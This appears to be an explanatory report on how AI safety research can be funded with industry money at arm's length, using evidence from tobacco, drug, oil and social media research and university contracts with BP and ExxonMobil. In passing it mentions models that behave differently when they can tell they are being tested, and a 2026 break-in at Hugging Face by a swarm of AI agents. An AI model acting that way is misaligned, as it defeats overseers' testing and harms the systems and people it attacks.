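# Arm's-length funding of AI safety research with industry money

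## Background: who pays for AI safety research and why separation is sought

In arm's-length funding, the party that pays for research does not make the decisions about it. Universities, charities and governments have tried versions of this for decades, usually because an industry had money to study the harms of its own products but few people trusted it to spend that money impartially. Tobacco, gambling, alcohol, oil and car companies have all paid for research in this way. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies hold much of the money that could pay for outside research into the safety of their products.

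AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Most of it concerns general-purpose models, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. A researcher might test whether a chatbot meaningfully helps a novice make a pathogen, or look for a training method that makes a model behave as its designers intend. Others build monitors that detect when a model misbehaves, or study how society should respond when prevention fails. The research aims to make systems more trustworthy rather than more powerful, but these goals overlap because a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product.

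Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, do much of this work themselves. They have the models, the records of how people use them and many of the best researchers. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in companies' assessments of themselves. First, companies miss problems, because members of a close team stop voicing doubts and no single firm can foresee everything its product will do. Second, commercial pressure can push safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product ships on time. Two outside government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems before some releases that the developers then fixed.

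Even correct findings are of limited use if nobody believes them. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit research organisation complained that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look "extremely robust". Research from outside industry may also be distrusted. Another interviewee suspected that people in AI safety are prejudiced against work from traditional academia.

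Developers also neglect some kinds of safety research, according to *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a statement by a grantmaking fund. It argues that they favour work that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous capabilities, over theory and the close study of small models. Some of its examples are probably out of date, but the argument is plausible, because a firm with enormous computing power will tend to study questions that computing power can answer.

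Separation matters most for safety questions whose answers might delay a release, lead to a new law or show that an advertised safeguard does not work. A developer has little reason to distort research on how to stop its model leaking customers' data, because it benefits from knowing the answer.

### Research and audits

The White House says six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Auditing differs from research. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of one organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, ending in an assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Researchers study questions that aren't specific to one company, such as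 whether models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. If a project succeeds, its findings apply to many companies' products, and auditors can use its methods.

Organisations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, often both publish general findings and examine particular models by agreement with the developers. Such groups are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and company payments.

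Audits and research both suffer when the company being studied pays for them. Auditors who compete for a company's contracts may drift towards conclusions that please it, as Brundage and colleagues think happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Remedies like these can work reasonably well for audits because everyone knows what the auditor was supposed to check. Research has no such standard, and nobody can compare a study with the one the funder chose not to pay for. But a company can hand over a research budget years ahead, before anyone knows what the studies will find, which makes it easier to separate the funder from research than from an audit of next month's model.

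### Who has the money, and the models

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that act with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that one of them, the non-profit Redwood Research, had received $36 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient's CEO, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this sort of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

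Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, and a thousandth of that would have covered that grant. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites the figure to show how far company budgets exceed those of independent researchers. Most of the money presumably goes to building products, so the figure shows what one company could afford rather than what it spends on safety. Public bodies have much less. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than a hundred technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has considerably fewer resources. Berger added that government institutes have had trouble retaining staff.

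Philanthropists can spend more than that, but they spread it across many causes. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a July 2026 digest of grantmakers, ranks Coefficient as by far the biggest funder in AI safety. In September, Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion over the year across everything it funds, including global health and farm animal welfare.

Far larger sums may be on the way. Smith reports an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets, enough for roughly $40 billion of giving a year to causes of every kind. Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). This money would raise a different problem, because the donors would owe it to the value of AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Stan concludes that independent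 scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

Besides money, researchers need models to study, and universities rarely build them. Industry produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers decide who may look inside a model and for how long, and they seldom let outsiders see training data or internal workings. Researchers' computing power is also limited, and industry also donates some of it. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing power over five years for AI safety research in the UK, Carrillo reports in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026).

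Taking companies' money directly would ease the shortage, but in other industries, company-funded studies tend to favor the company that paid for them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues collect several examples. Research funded by drug and device makers reports higher effectiveness, and scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Reviewers with soda funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

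These correlations can arise without anyone cheating. A company can produce the same pattern through industrial selection, which means funding scientists whose honest methods already tend to give welcome results. Remedies have to account for this, because guaranteeing researchers the freedom to publish does not change who gets funded. Researchers may need the developers' money to work at the necessary scale, but accepting it may give outsiders good reason to discount their work.

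### The designs

Arm's-length designs are meant to let researchers use industry money without the funder influencing their work. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes a grant program without this separation. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, offered outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, one of its own products, and listed the research directions it found promising. Although this is not improper and may well lead to good research, the funder suggests the questions, receives the applications and supplies the research tool.

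A funder can shape research at six points, from the choice of question to the researcher's hope of future money, and each design closes off some of them. Eight designs recur:

- Under a protective contract, the company pays researchers directly but signs away stated powers, such as a veto over publication.
- An industry-funded charity lives on firms' voluntary donations, while its own trustees decide what to support.
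- A pooled fund combines the money of several donors without tying any contribution to a particular grant; the AI Safety Fund, which developers announced with $10 million, is the best-known AI example.
- With a government intermediary, the company gives its money to a public science agency, which chooses the researchers on its own judgement.
- A blind trust places a trustee between the two sides, to hide the donor's identity from the recipient, the recipient's from the donor, or both.
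- To create an endowment, the donor hands over capital for good, and its income or gradual spending pays for the work.
- A statutory levy is a charge that firms in an industry must pay by law for a stated purpose.
- In a joint institute, government and industry share the cost of a research body, as the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers do with the Health Effects Institute (HEI), an air pollution research body that dates from 1980.

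A single company could adopt some of these designs on its own. It could sign a protective contract or endow a fund next month, whereas a levy requires legislation and a joint institute requires a willing government. The designs can also be combined. For example, a charity can hold an endowment, and a levy can finance a pooled fund.

### Why the evidence comes from older industries

The few arrangements of this kind in AI are mostly very new, so there is little evidence by which to judge their designs. Thinking Machines' grants and Nvidia's gift both date from the second half of 2026. Even on the narrower question of who should pay auditors, Brundage and colleagues considered alternatives including payment by insurers, regulator-controlled pools and industry-wide levies, but declined to recommend any, partly because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

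Funding designs are hard to judge while they are new. A fund can easily look independent in its first year, before it has published anything its donors dislike. The real test comes after an unwelcome result, when donors may stop paying or staff may grow cautious about the next topic. It can also take outsiders decades to learn what a company knew. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that in the late 1970s Exxon had strong evidence of climate change and remarkably accurate projections of warming, and chose not to disclose them. Funding arrangements in tobacco, gambling, alcohol, oil and vehicles are old enough to have come under strain, and some of the documents have become public.

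The comparison holds on the central point, since in both cases the party under study pays for the research. It is weaker on motive, because leading AI developers, unlike the tobacco companies, talk openly about catastrophic risks and publish research on them. Still, a company can be open about risk in general but reticent about a particular product, and it can fund sound research that draws attention elsewhere. Coca-Cola funded extensive work on sedentary living as a cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research into asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. An AI developer with similar motives could generously fund research on criminals who misuse its models and fund none on its own decisions about when to release them.

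AI also changes much faster than cigarettes or car exhaust. Diesel exhaust will be much the same at the end of a two-year study, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI developer's next update can make a sound conclusion misleading almost at once. Outside evaluators of AI models often get days, and rarely more than a few weeks, while aviation regulators take months to certify an aircraft. Careful grantmaking is hard to fit to this pace. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an established funder in AI safety, closed its main 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, although it also runs a quicker scheme.

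The larger difference is that the AI company controls what is being studied. A tobacco researcher could buy cigarettes in a shop, and anyone can sample city air. An AI researcher can send questions to a public product, but the developer runs it on its own machines, may change it without notice and can keep other versions for internal use.

Social media research shows how a company can affect a study of its own product. Meta and a group of academics studied the effects of Meta's platform around the 2020 US election, using analysis plans publicly registered in advance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that during the study Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without disclosing them, and that these reduced the amount of such content on the platform. The journals' reviewers and editors did not know about the measures when they assessed the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues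 compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. Registering the plans did not prevent the problem because they restricted only the analysis, and Meta could still change the platform.

Researchers can avoid this problem by working on open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. But these models trail the best closed ones by some months, and studying a downloaded copy teaches researchers little about the filters, monitoring and internal decisions that surround a commercial product.

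## What it means for research to be independent of its funder

Research is independent of its funder to the extent that the funder cannot use the money to steer it. A university team may be free to publish whatever it finds and still be only partly independent, because the company funding it chose the question and prepared the data.

A funder can steer research by setting the question, picking the researcher, controlling the design and data, controlling publication, stopping the money, or offering more of it. A contract can assign the first four powers to somebody else. The fear of losing money and the hope of getting more are much harder to write rules about, and they can affect a project even if the funder never interferes.

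### The control points in practice

Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how two law firms that represented cigarette companies paid for research projects chosen by their lawyers. Some projects studied genetic factors in lung disease, or the effects of stress and low-protein diets on health. These are reasonable things to study, but each new cause of illness also gave cigarette companies something else to blame. This is agenda control, meaning influence over which questions researchers study, as distinct from what they conclude.

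A funder can also select applicants to serve its own interests. Bero reports that one of Philip Morris's criteria for supporting a research application was whether the work would make the company more credible.

Design choices can greatly affect a study's findings without looking suspicious. Twitter, now X, tested whether fact-checking notes written by its users could slow the spread of misinformation. The researchers measured how much engagement with a post fell once it carried a note, and found a meaningful drop. But most of the sharing had already happened by then, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on industry influence, so a study of total sharing would have reached a very different conclusion.

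*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a simulation to show how much a company can influence policymakers by controlling publication alone. Suppose a company wants people to prefer an old treatment that works 50 per cent of the time to a new one that works 55 per cent of the time. With enough money to test the new treatment on 1,000 patients, the company could run one large trial, which would almost certainly show that the new treatment is better. Or it could run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the failures. Policymakers would then see about 450 genuine results, all of them failures. This extreme case is artificial, but in the simulation smaller studies always served the company better.

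A funder's power to stop the money is easiest to see inside companies, which can dismiss their researchers. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract published work on problems with large language models. A professor on a company grant has more protection than an employee, but assistants paid from that grant may not.

The hope of future money can influence researchers who have no current sponsor. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the clinical researcher Adrian Hernandez recalled a very large drug trial that finished in 2011 with fairly neutral results. The sponsor had little interest in paying for further analysis, but a colleague told Hernandez to keep the data because it could make his career. Another company might want the data one day, and Hernandez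 thought he might then favour questions that suited it without quite noticing. He considered this influence much harder to track than an existing sponsor's.

Passing a donor's money through an intermediary does not necessarily remove this hope of further funding. The researchers may stop thinking about what the donor wants, but if the intermediary needs another donation next year, its staff will have to think about it.

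### Honesty, accuracy, disclosure and appearance

Independence requires more than honesty, because honest researchers can serve a funder's purposes without knowing it. Weatherall and colleagues recount that the asbestos research tobacco companies promoted included convincing work by Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, and that the industry's research body supported this work. The science was sound, and the industry exerted its influence by choosing which good research to support and promote.

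Independence is also separate from accuracy. Exxon's undisclosed climate projections were accurate but not independent, because the company decided who would see them. Meanwhile, fossil fuel companies paid groups that stressed the uncertainty of climate science, as David Michaels, a professor of public health, told the National Academies workshop. An interested party can also be right when a disinterested one is wrong. When tobacco companies attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1992 assessment of second-hand smoke, some of their criticisms were valid, and Bero writes that the agency improved the report in response.

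Disclosure tells readers that a company paid for the research, but often not what the company did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. Ninety-five of the articles disclosed industry funding, but only 20 of those described the sponsor's role. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the writing. Readers of the other 75 had to guess how much control the sponsor had.

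The 16 Cities Study measured Americans' exposure to second-hand smoke, and the tobacco industry used it to argue that exposure at work was low compared with exposure at home. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* concludes that the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds was extensively involved in designing and running the study, and that none of the publications or presentations made this clear. The analysis also combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not.

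A funder can fairly easily make research look independent. In 1954 the American tobacco companies set up a research committee and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. The committee's stated purpose was to support research on tobacco and health, but according to Weatherall and colleagues, it mainly found, funded and promoted science that cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. A funder can give a committee a separate name and a respected scientist as its head under almost any arrangement, so neither is much evidence about who makes the decisions.

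### Does sponsorship go with favourable results?

The best evidence comes from medicine, which has thousands of clinical trials, most of whose reports declare who paid. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues pooled this evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

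Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as studies with other sponsors to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of the other studies favoured the product, for example, about 76% of the company-sponsored ones would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely (1.19 to 1.51) to draw favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

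Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored trials and others on most of the standard quality checks, such as how the trials assigned patients to treatments. The company-sponsored trials did better at concealing who was receiving which treatment. Lundh and colleagues attributed the gap to biases that the checks do not catch. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) lists several possible ones. A company can compare its drug with an unsuitable dose of a rival, measure a convenient stand-in for the outcome patients care about, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

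The gap was far larger in reviews of research on passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Those by authors with tobacco industry affiliations were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless, according to a 1998 BMJ news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

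The 88 is a ratio of odds, which makes large differences look larger. If 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another reached a conclusion, the ratio of the odds would be 81, although the percentages differ only ninefold. The gap is still enormous, and a similar one has appeared in research on e-cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications, in which 95.1 per cent of the studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, against 7.7 per cent of those with tobacco industry funding.

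These comparisons cannot show why the pattern exists. The companies may have pressured researchers, or picked researchers who already agreed with them. In medicine, the pattern could also arise without any bias, because a firm that drops its weak drugs early will sponsor more trials that succeed. That explanation doesn't work for passive smoking, where all the reviewers were assessing the same exposure and could read the same studies. An average also cannot show that a particular study is wrong. Many company-sponsored trials reach favourable conclusions because the drug works.

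These comparisons sort studies by who paid and mostly ignore what the funder controlled, which is their most awkward gap for anyone designing an arm's-length fund. A company that designed the trial and drafted the article counts the same as one that only provided money. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the bias a firewall (a rule or body that keeps a donor out of a given decision) would remove.

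*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among 409 prominent trials with industry money, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. A second funder may restrain the first, but companies may also prefer to pay the whole cost of the trials they feel surest about.

### Industrial selection

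Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner gave industrial selection its name in 2017, and simple arithmetic is enough to show how it works.

Suppose a hundred laboratories study whether a product is harmful, and each publishes one study a year. Fifty use a method that finds harm 80 per cent of the time, and the other fifty use one that finds it 20 per cent of the time. In AI safety, the first method might be to attack a model and the second to observe it in ordinary use. Each laboratory believes in its own method. The first group publishes 40 studies a year that find harm and the second publishes 10, so half of the hundred studies find harm.

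Now a donor gives the second group enough money to double its output, attaches no conditions and never asks to see a draft. The second group publishes 100 studies, of which 20 find harm, while the first group still publishes 50, of which 40 find harm. Together, 60 of the 150 studies find harm, so the share has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent without anyone misbehaving.

Public money does not automatically correct this. Suppose a government agency pays for 60 more studies. If it rewards productivity by funding only the busiest laboratories, all 60 go to the second group, and the share finding harm falls further, to about 34 per cent. If it chooses at random from all hundred laboratories, the share recovers to about 43 per cent on average, still well below where it started.

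Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto describe computer simulations in which Holman and Bruner found the same tendency. Industrial selection can occur only when scientists in a field use varied methods, productive scientists are rewarded, and a company is free to choose whom it funds. Under these conditions, a public agency that awarded grants on merit made the bias worse, because the scientists with industry money had published more. An agency that ignored industry-funded work when judging productivity helped, but it had to know which work industry had funded.

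In one real case, some heart researchers believed that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, while others doubted it. Companies funded the believers. In trials that counted irregular heartbeats, the drugs looked highly successful. Later trials that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing people, but by then thousands of patients had died. The researchers who had supported the drugs were mistaken, but they had done nothing unethical.

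One weakness of the simulations is that the company knows in advance which scientists will give it results it likes. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's version, the company starts without this knowledge and learns over 400 rounds which of 100 scientists to fund, by trying them out and looking at what they conclude. The company still disrupted agreement on the truth, and when the scientists' methods varied enough, it could move most of them to the wrong answer. A second funder that gave out money at random made this harder.

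They suggest that real agencies should explore lotteries, and note that most lottery schemes admit only proposals that have passed a quality check. But their model favors the company in other ways. The company can fund as many scientists as it likes, and the scientists never change their methods, whereas real researchers argue about methods and sometimes abandon bad ones. The simulations make industrial selection a credible explanation for the medical evidence, but they cannot show how much of that evidence it explains.

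### Industry ties in social media research

Technology research has far fewer comparisons of this kind than medicine, but *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) counts researchers' ties to technology companies. It covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several related journals. An article counted as having a tie if, within the three to five years covered by the journals' disclosure rules, any author had taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with its employees.

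By this measure, 49 per cent of the articles had a tie, but only 20 per cent contained any sign of one. Of the 227 articles with a declaration of no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties.

Only 21 per cent of the authors had a tie to industry, and the top tenth accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. But the most involved researchers tended to be prominent, and prominent researchers also judge other people's work. Academic editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers for which the editor was known, and none of the published articles mentioned the editor's ties.

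When they include peer reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one article in five was free of industry ties from start to finish. This figure is less certain than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who agreed to be named.

A tie is also much weaker than control. Writing a paper with a Google employee counts as a tie, even if Google paid nothing and the paper was about something else, and collaboration was the most common kind. But the search missed a lot of company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public sources had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Two of the four researchers belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, as they disclose.

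Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This is what one would expect if companies preferred research on their users to research on their products. But the data cannot show whether the money changed what scientists studied, whether companies chose scientists who already studied users, or whether well-known scientists attract companies.

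In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the suspected tactic industrial distraction and list it with other routes of influence. Several correspond to control points, as when companies fund selectively, favour designs that are unlikely to reveal harm, or publish what suits them. But companies also bury their own staff's research and promote outside research that happens to help them. In documents given to the US Congress, four Meta employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some data. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

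No design for funding outside researchers can prevent a company from promoting only the results that suit it. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a propagandist who pays for no research and only passes on genuine results from independent scientists, choosing those that support the wrong conclusion. In many runs, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers were harder to fool when they listened to more of the scientists directly, so independent research protects the public better if someone also reports all of it.

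### Six questions for a funding design

A funding design can still be judged on what it does at each control point:

1. **The question:** who decides what to study, and may the researchers study the funder's own products and decisions?
2. **The researcher:** who picks the people, and who picked the pickers? A panel of eminent scientists is less reassuring if the company appointed them.
3. **The design and data:** who chooses the methods and measures, and can the researchers check any data that the company supplies?
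4. **Publication:** can the funder block, delay or edit a paper, and would anyone find out about a study that never appeared?
5. **Stopping the money:** who can end the payments, how quickly, and on what grounds?
6. **Future money:** who will need the funder's goodwill when the present money runs out, whether that is the researcher, the university or the intermediary that made the grant?

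## Direct contracts: oil companies and university energy centres

A contract between a company and a university provides the least separation between funder and researcher. The company pays the researchers directly, and their independence depends on the contract and on the university's rules and habits. Oil companies have signed many of these contracts. *Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn, 2010) identified more than 55 large research agreements between energy companies and American universities over about a decade, worth between $1 million and $500 million each.

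Most of the agreements that Washburn examined in detail paid for work on new fuels, so the conflict of interest was milder than in tobacco research. A company that hopes to sell fuel made from grass needs to know whether the process works. But university energy centres also publish reports on energy policy, and an oil company gains a lot if those reports favour natural gas. An AI developer could be in both positions with the same university, depending on which safety questions it paid for.

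A few contract terms largely determine how much control the company keeps:

- Seats on the governing body give the company votes on the research programme and the budget.
- Rules on project selection settle who judges professors' proposals and whether the company must approve the winners.
- Publication clauses let the company read papers early, so that it can remove trade secrets or apply for a patent. The important detail is the longest delay it can impose.
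- Ownership clauses divide up the rights to inventions. The company often gets a licence to use them, which may shut out everyone else.
- A research exemption lets researchers share their data and methods with other academics, who can then check the results.
- Some contracts allow company staff to work on campus, even in private laboratories.
- Termination clauses set out when each side can leave.

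### BP at Berkeley

In 2006 BP invited several groups of universities to compete for $500 million over ten years, mainly for research on biofuels. In February 2007 it chose the University of California, Berkeley, together with the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. Their new Energy Biosciences Institute would spend at least $35 million a year on open academic research. The other $15 million or so a year would pay for BP's own confidential work, in laboratories that it leased on campus.

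Berkeley had already been through a similar argument. In 1998 the Swiss company Novartis agreed to pay $25 million over five years for research in one Berkeley department, and the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, hired a team from Michigan State University to study the deal. The team found that the critics' worst fears had not come true, according to The Berkeley Daily Planet's *UC Academic Senate Confirms BP Contract* (2007). But it advised against further deals involving a whole department or a large number of professors, and the BP institute would draw on about 120 professors across the three institutions.

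Berkeley's chancellor, Robert Birgeneau, defended the BP deal on grounds of academic freedom, calling it "abhorrent" to stop colleagues from doing their research because of who was paying. Robert Post, a Yale law professor who had taught at Berkeley for twenty years, disagreed in The Berkeley Daily Planet's *UC-BP Debate Reveals ‘Two Cultures’ Schism* (2007). He argued that academic freedom belongs to the faculty as a body and covers its decisions about appointments and the quality of work. Birgeneau had hired two scientists for the institute without consulting the Senate. Post's collective version of academic freedom does more for independence, because professors who can accept any money can also agree to bad terms.

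The faculty split by subject. Of the 153 professors who signed a petition to let the deal go ahead, all but two came from the physical and biological sciences, and at least 19 were named in the proposal to BP. Another 130, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, signed a petition for more oversight. They wanted professors with no part in the deal to review the contract, but did not ask the university to refuse the money. In April the Senate instead assigned the review to the chairs of four of its own committees, and voted 186 to 82 against asking anyone to consider the Michigan State team's recommendations.

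Berkeley had proposed a governing board of three academics and two members from BP, but the contract the parties signed in November created a board of eight, with four from each side. Beth Burnside, Berkeley's vice chancellor for research, defended the change in the San Francisco Chronicle's *BP research partnership contract is finally signed* (2007), saying it was fair for each side to have a veto and that this would encourage cooperation. A separate executive committee, made up mostly of academics, would choose the projects, and the board could only accept or reject the whole list.

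This was a safeguard, since BP could not quietly strike out one awkward project. But the executive committee chose the projects, and Washburn found that by September 2010 ten of its eleven academic members led projects that BP was funding. Berkeley replied that members left the room when the committee discussed their own proposals. That kept professors from voting for their own grants, but it did little about their shared interest in keeping BP happy.

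BP could read papers 30 days before publication and delay them for up to 60 more days while it applied for a patent. It could also ask the researchers to delete its confidential information. The contract allowed up to 50 BP employees on campus, and 16 were working there in 2010. Critics said these employees' secret research broke Berkeley's ban on research that could not be published, while the university said the ban covered only academic research. A faculty committee feared that BP's earlier promises not to compete with other institutions in certain areas would limit what the institute could study.

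In December 2014 BP announced that it was withdrawing $75 million of the $500 million, according to the news site Investigate Midwest. The contract had ruled out such a withdrawal for the first three years, unless the universities broke its terms, but that period had long since ended. California Magazine, as quoted in IPBiz's *BP pulls plug on funding UC/Berkeley biofuel work* (2015), put the cut at nearly a third of the funding for 2015, with larger cuts to follow, and estimated that 150 researchers, students and support staff would lose their jobs.

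Nobody seems to have suggested that BP was punishing the institute for its findings. Christopher Rao, who led research at the Illinois site, blamed falling oil and gas prices and BP's weak finances after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. His team was about to demonstrate two of the institute's technologies at pilot scale. BP had also ended a smaller biofuel project at Arizona State University in 2009, because that line of research no longer suited its business. A company may end a research programme because its plans have changed, even if it has no objection to the results. By Washburn's estimate, the whole $500 million was only about a quarter of one per cent of BP's likely profits over the decade.

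### ExxonMobil and others at Stanford

Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project began in December 2002 with commitments of $100 million from ExxonMobil, $50 million each from General Electric and Toyota, and $25 million from the oilfield company Schlumberger. It was set up to do fundamental research on technologies that would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The four companies held all four votes on the management committee, which approved the budget and the choice of projects. Stanford's project director sat on the committee without a vote.

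On paper this is much weaker than Berkeley's arrangement. Stanford answered that its director led the work and that independent experts had reviewed every full-length research programme after the first awards, under a procedure it had published online. Washburn's legal reviewers accepted that Stanford used outside experts but pointed out that the contract required them only if the companies' committee asked for them.

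In other ways the project was unusually open. Anything the companies told the researchers was non-confidential by default. The original contract stopped outsiders from licensing the project's patented inventions for five years, but a revised contract removed this restriction in 2008. The companies still chose which projects to fund, but gave up most of their control over the results.

Critics complained that the project, despite its name, could not fund research on climate change itself. Sally Benson, its director in 2010, said the focus on technology was deliberate, because new energy technologies needed fundamental research and universities were good at it. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it also let ExxonMobil sponsor a climate project that would never publish a finding about how much damage its products did.

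The sponsors also gained from Stanford's reputation. An advertisement in the *New York Times* carried the university's seal next to the project's logo, and Lynn Orr, then the project's director, signed it. The advertisement angered many staff and students, who thought it implied that climate science was still unsettled. Rules on choosing and publishing research would not have prevented this, because they do not cover how a sponsor uses the university's name.

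### Ten contracts compared

The Berkeley and Stanford contracts were two of the ten agreements in Washburn's review. Together, the ten brought in $833 million of confirmed company money over ten years. The Center for American Progress, which the Los Angeles Times (2010) described as a liberal research and advocacy group, published the review. Jeremiah Miller, a lawyer, analysed each contract against 17 questions that Washburn had based on a Cornell University faculty committee's advice about large corporate deals. Sean O'Connor, a law professor at the University of Washington, checked Miller's analysis.

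In nine of the ten agreements, the university side lacked a majority on the governing body. The tenth, Arizona State's, had no governing body. None of the ten required independent experts to review research proposals, although this wasn't relevant at Arizona State, where the contract named the projects in advance. In eight, academics lacked majority control over the choice of projects. According to the review's opening summary, companies fully controlled selection in those eight, but its detailed table doesn't quite support this, since some of the contracts shared the decision or left it vague.

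The contracts protected publication better. Nine of the ten affirmed the university's right to publish, but none kept to the 60-day maximum delay that the US National Institutes of Health recommends. The limits on delay ranged from 75 days, in a consortium led by the University of Texas, to a year at the Colorado School of Mines, where Chevron could delay even students' theses. Stanford's contract set a 60-day review period but no final limit if a patent application took longer, though Stanford insisted that 60 days was the maximum.

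Several universities objected that Washburn had judged them by their contracts and ignored what they did in practice. Graham Fleming, who had succeeded Burnside at Berkeley, called this a "fundamental methodological flaw" and said the university's conflict-of-interest rules applied to every research contract. Washburn's legal reviewers replied that, by its own terms, the BP contract was the entire agreement between the parties, so a voluntary practice could end at any time.

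The universities were right that contracts are an incomplete guide to practice, but practice can also be worse than the contract. The director of a biofuels centre run by four Colorado institutions told Washburn that the parties had agreed to give companies a larger role in choosing projects than the written agreement provided for.

The review shows what the contracts allowed sponsors to do, but it offers much less evidence about whether sponsors abused these powers. The ten contracts are also not a random sample. Washburn got most of them through public records laws, which do not cover private universities, and even public universities often stalled. Texas A&M released its contract with Chevron only after the state's attorney general ruled that it had to.

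The missing safeguards matter more for some research than for other research. If Chevron wants a better way to turn crop waste into fuel, it is fairly natural for it to help choose the projects. The same power would be much more worrying at a centre that advises governments on whether to burn gas.

### Do funded centres favour natural gas?

Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, tried to measure whether oil and gas money affects this kind of advice. They collected reports from 26 university energy centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and used public donor information to judge how much each centre depended on fossil fuel companies. They then used VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative text sounds, to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources.

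The study found that centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively when they mentioned natural gas, and sounded as positive about it as the American Gas Association, which promotes gas. At centres less dependent on such money, sentences about solar and hydro power scored as more positive than those about gas. The heavily funded centres also sounded more positive when they named their own donors. Only 23 per cent of the reports that MIT, Columbia and Stanford's centres published between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged any funding, so readers would often not have known about it.

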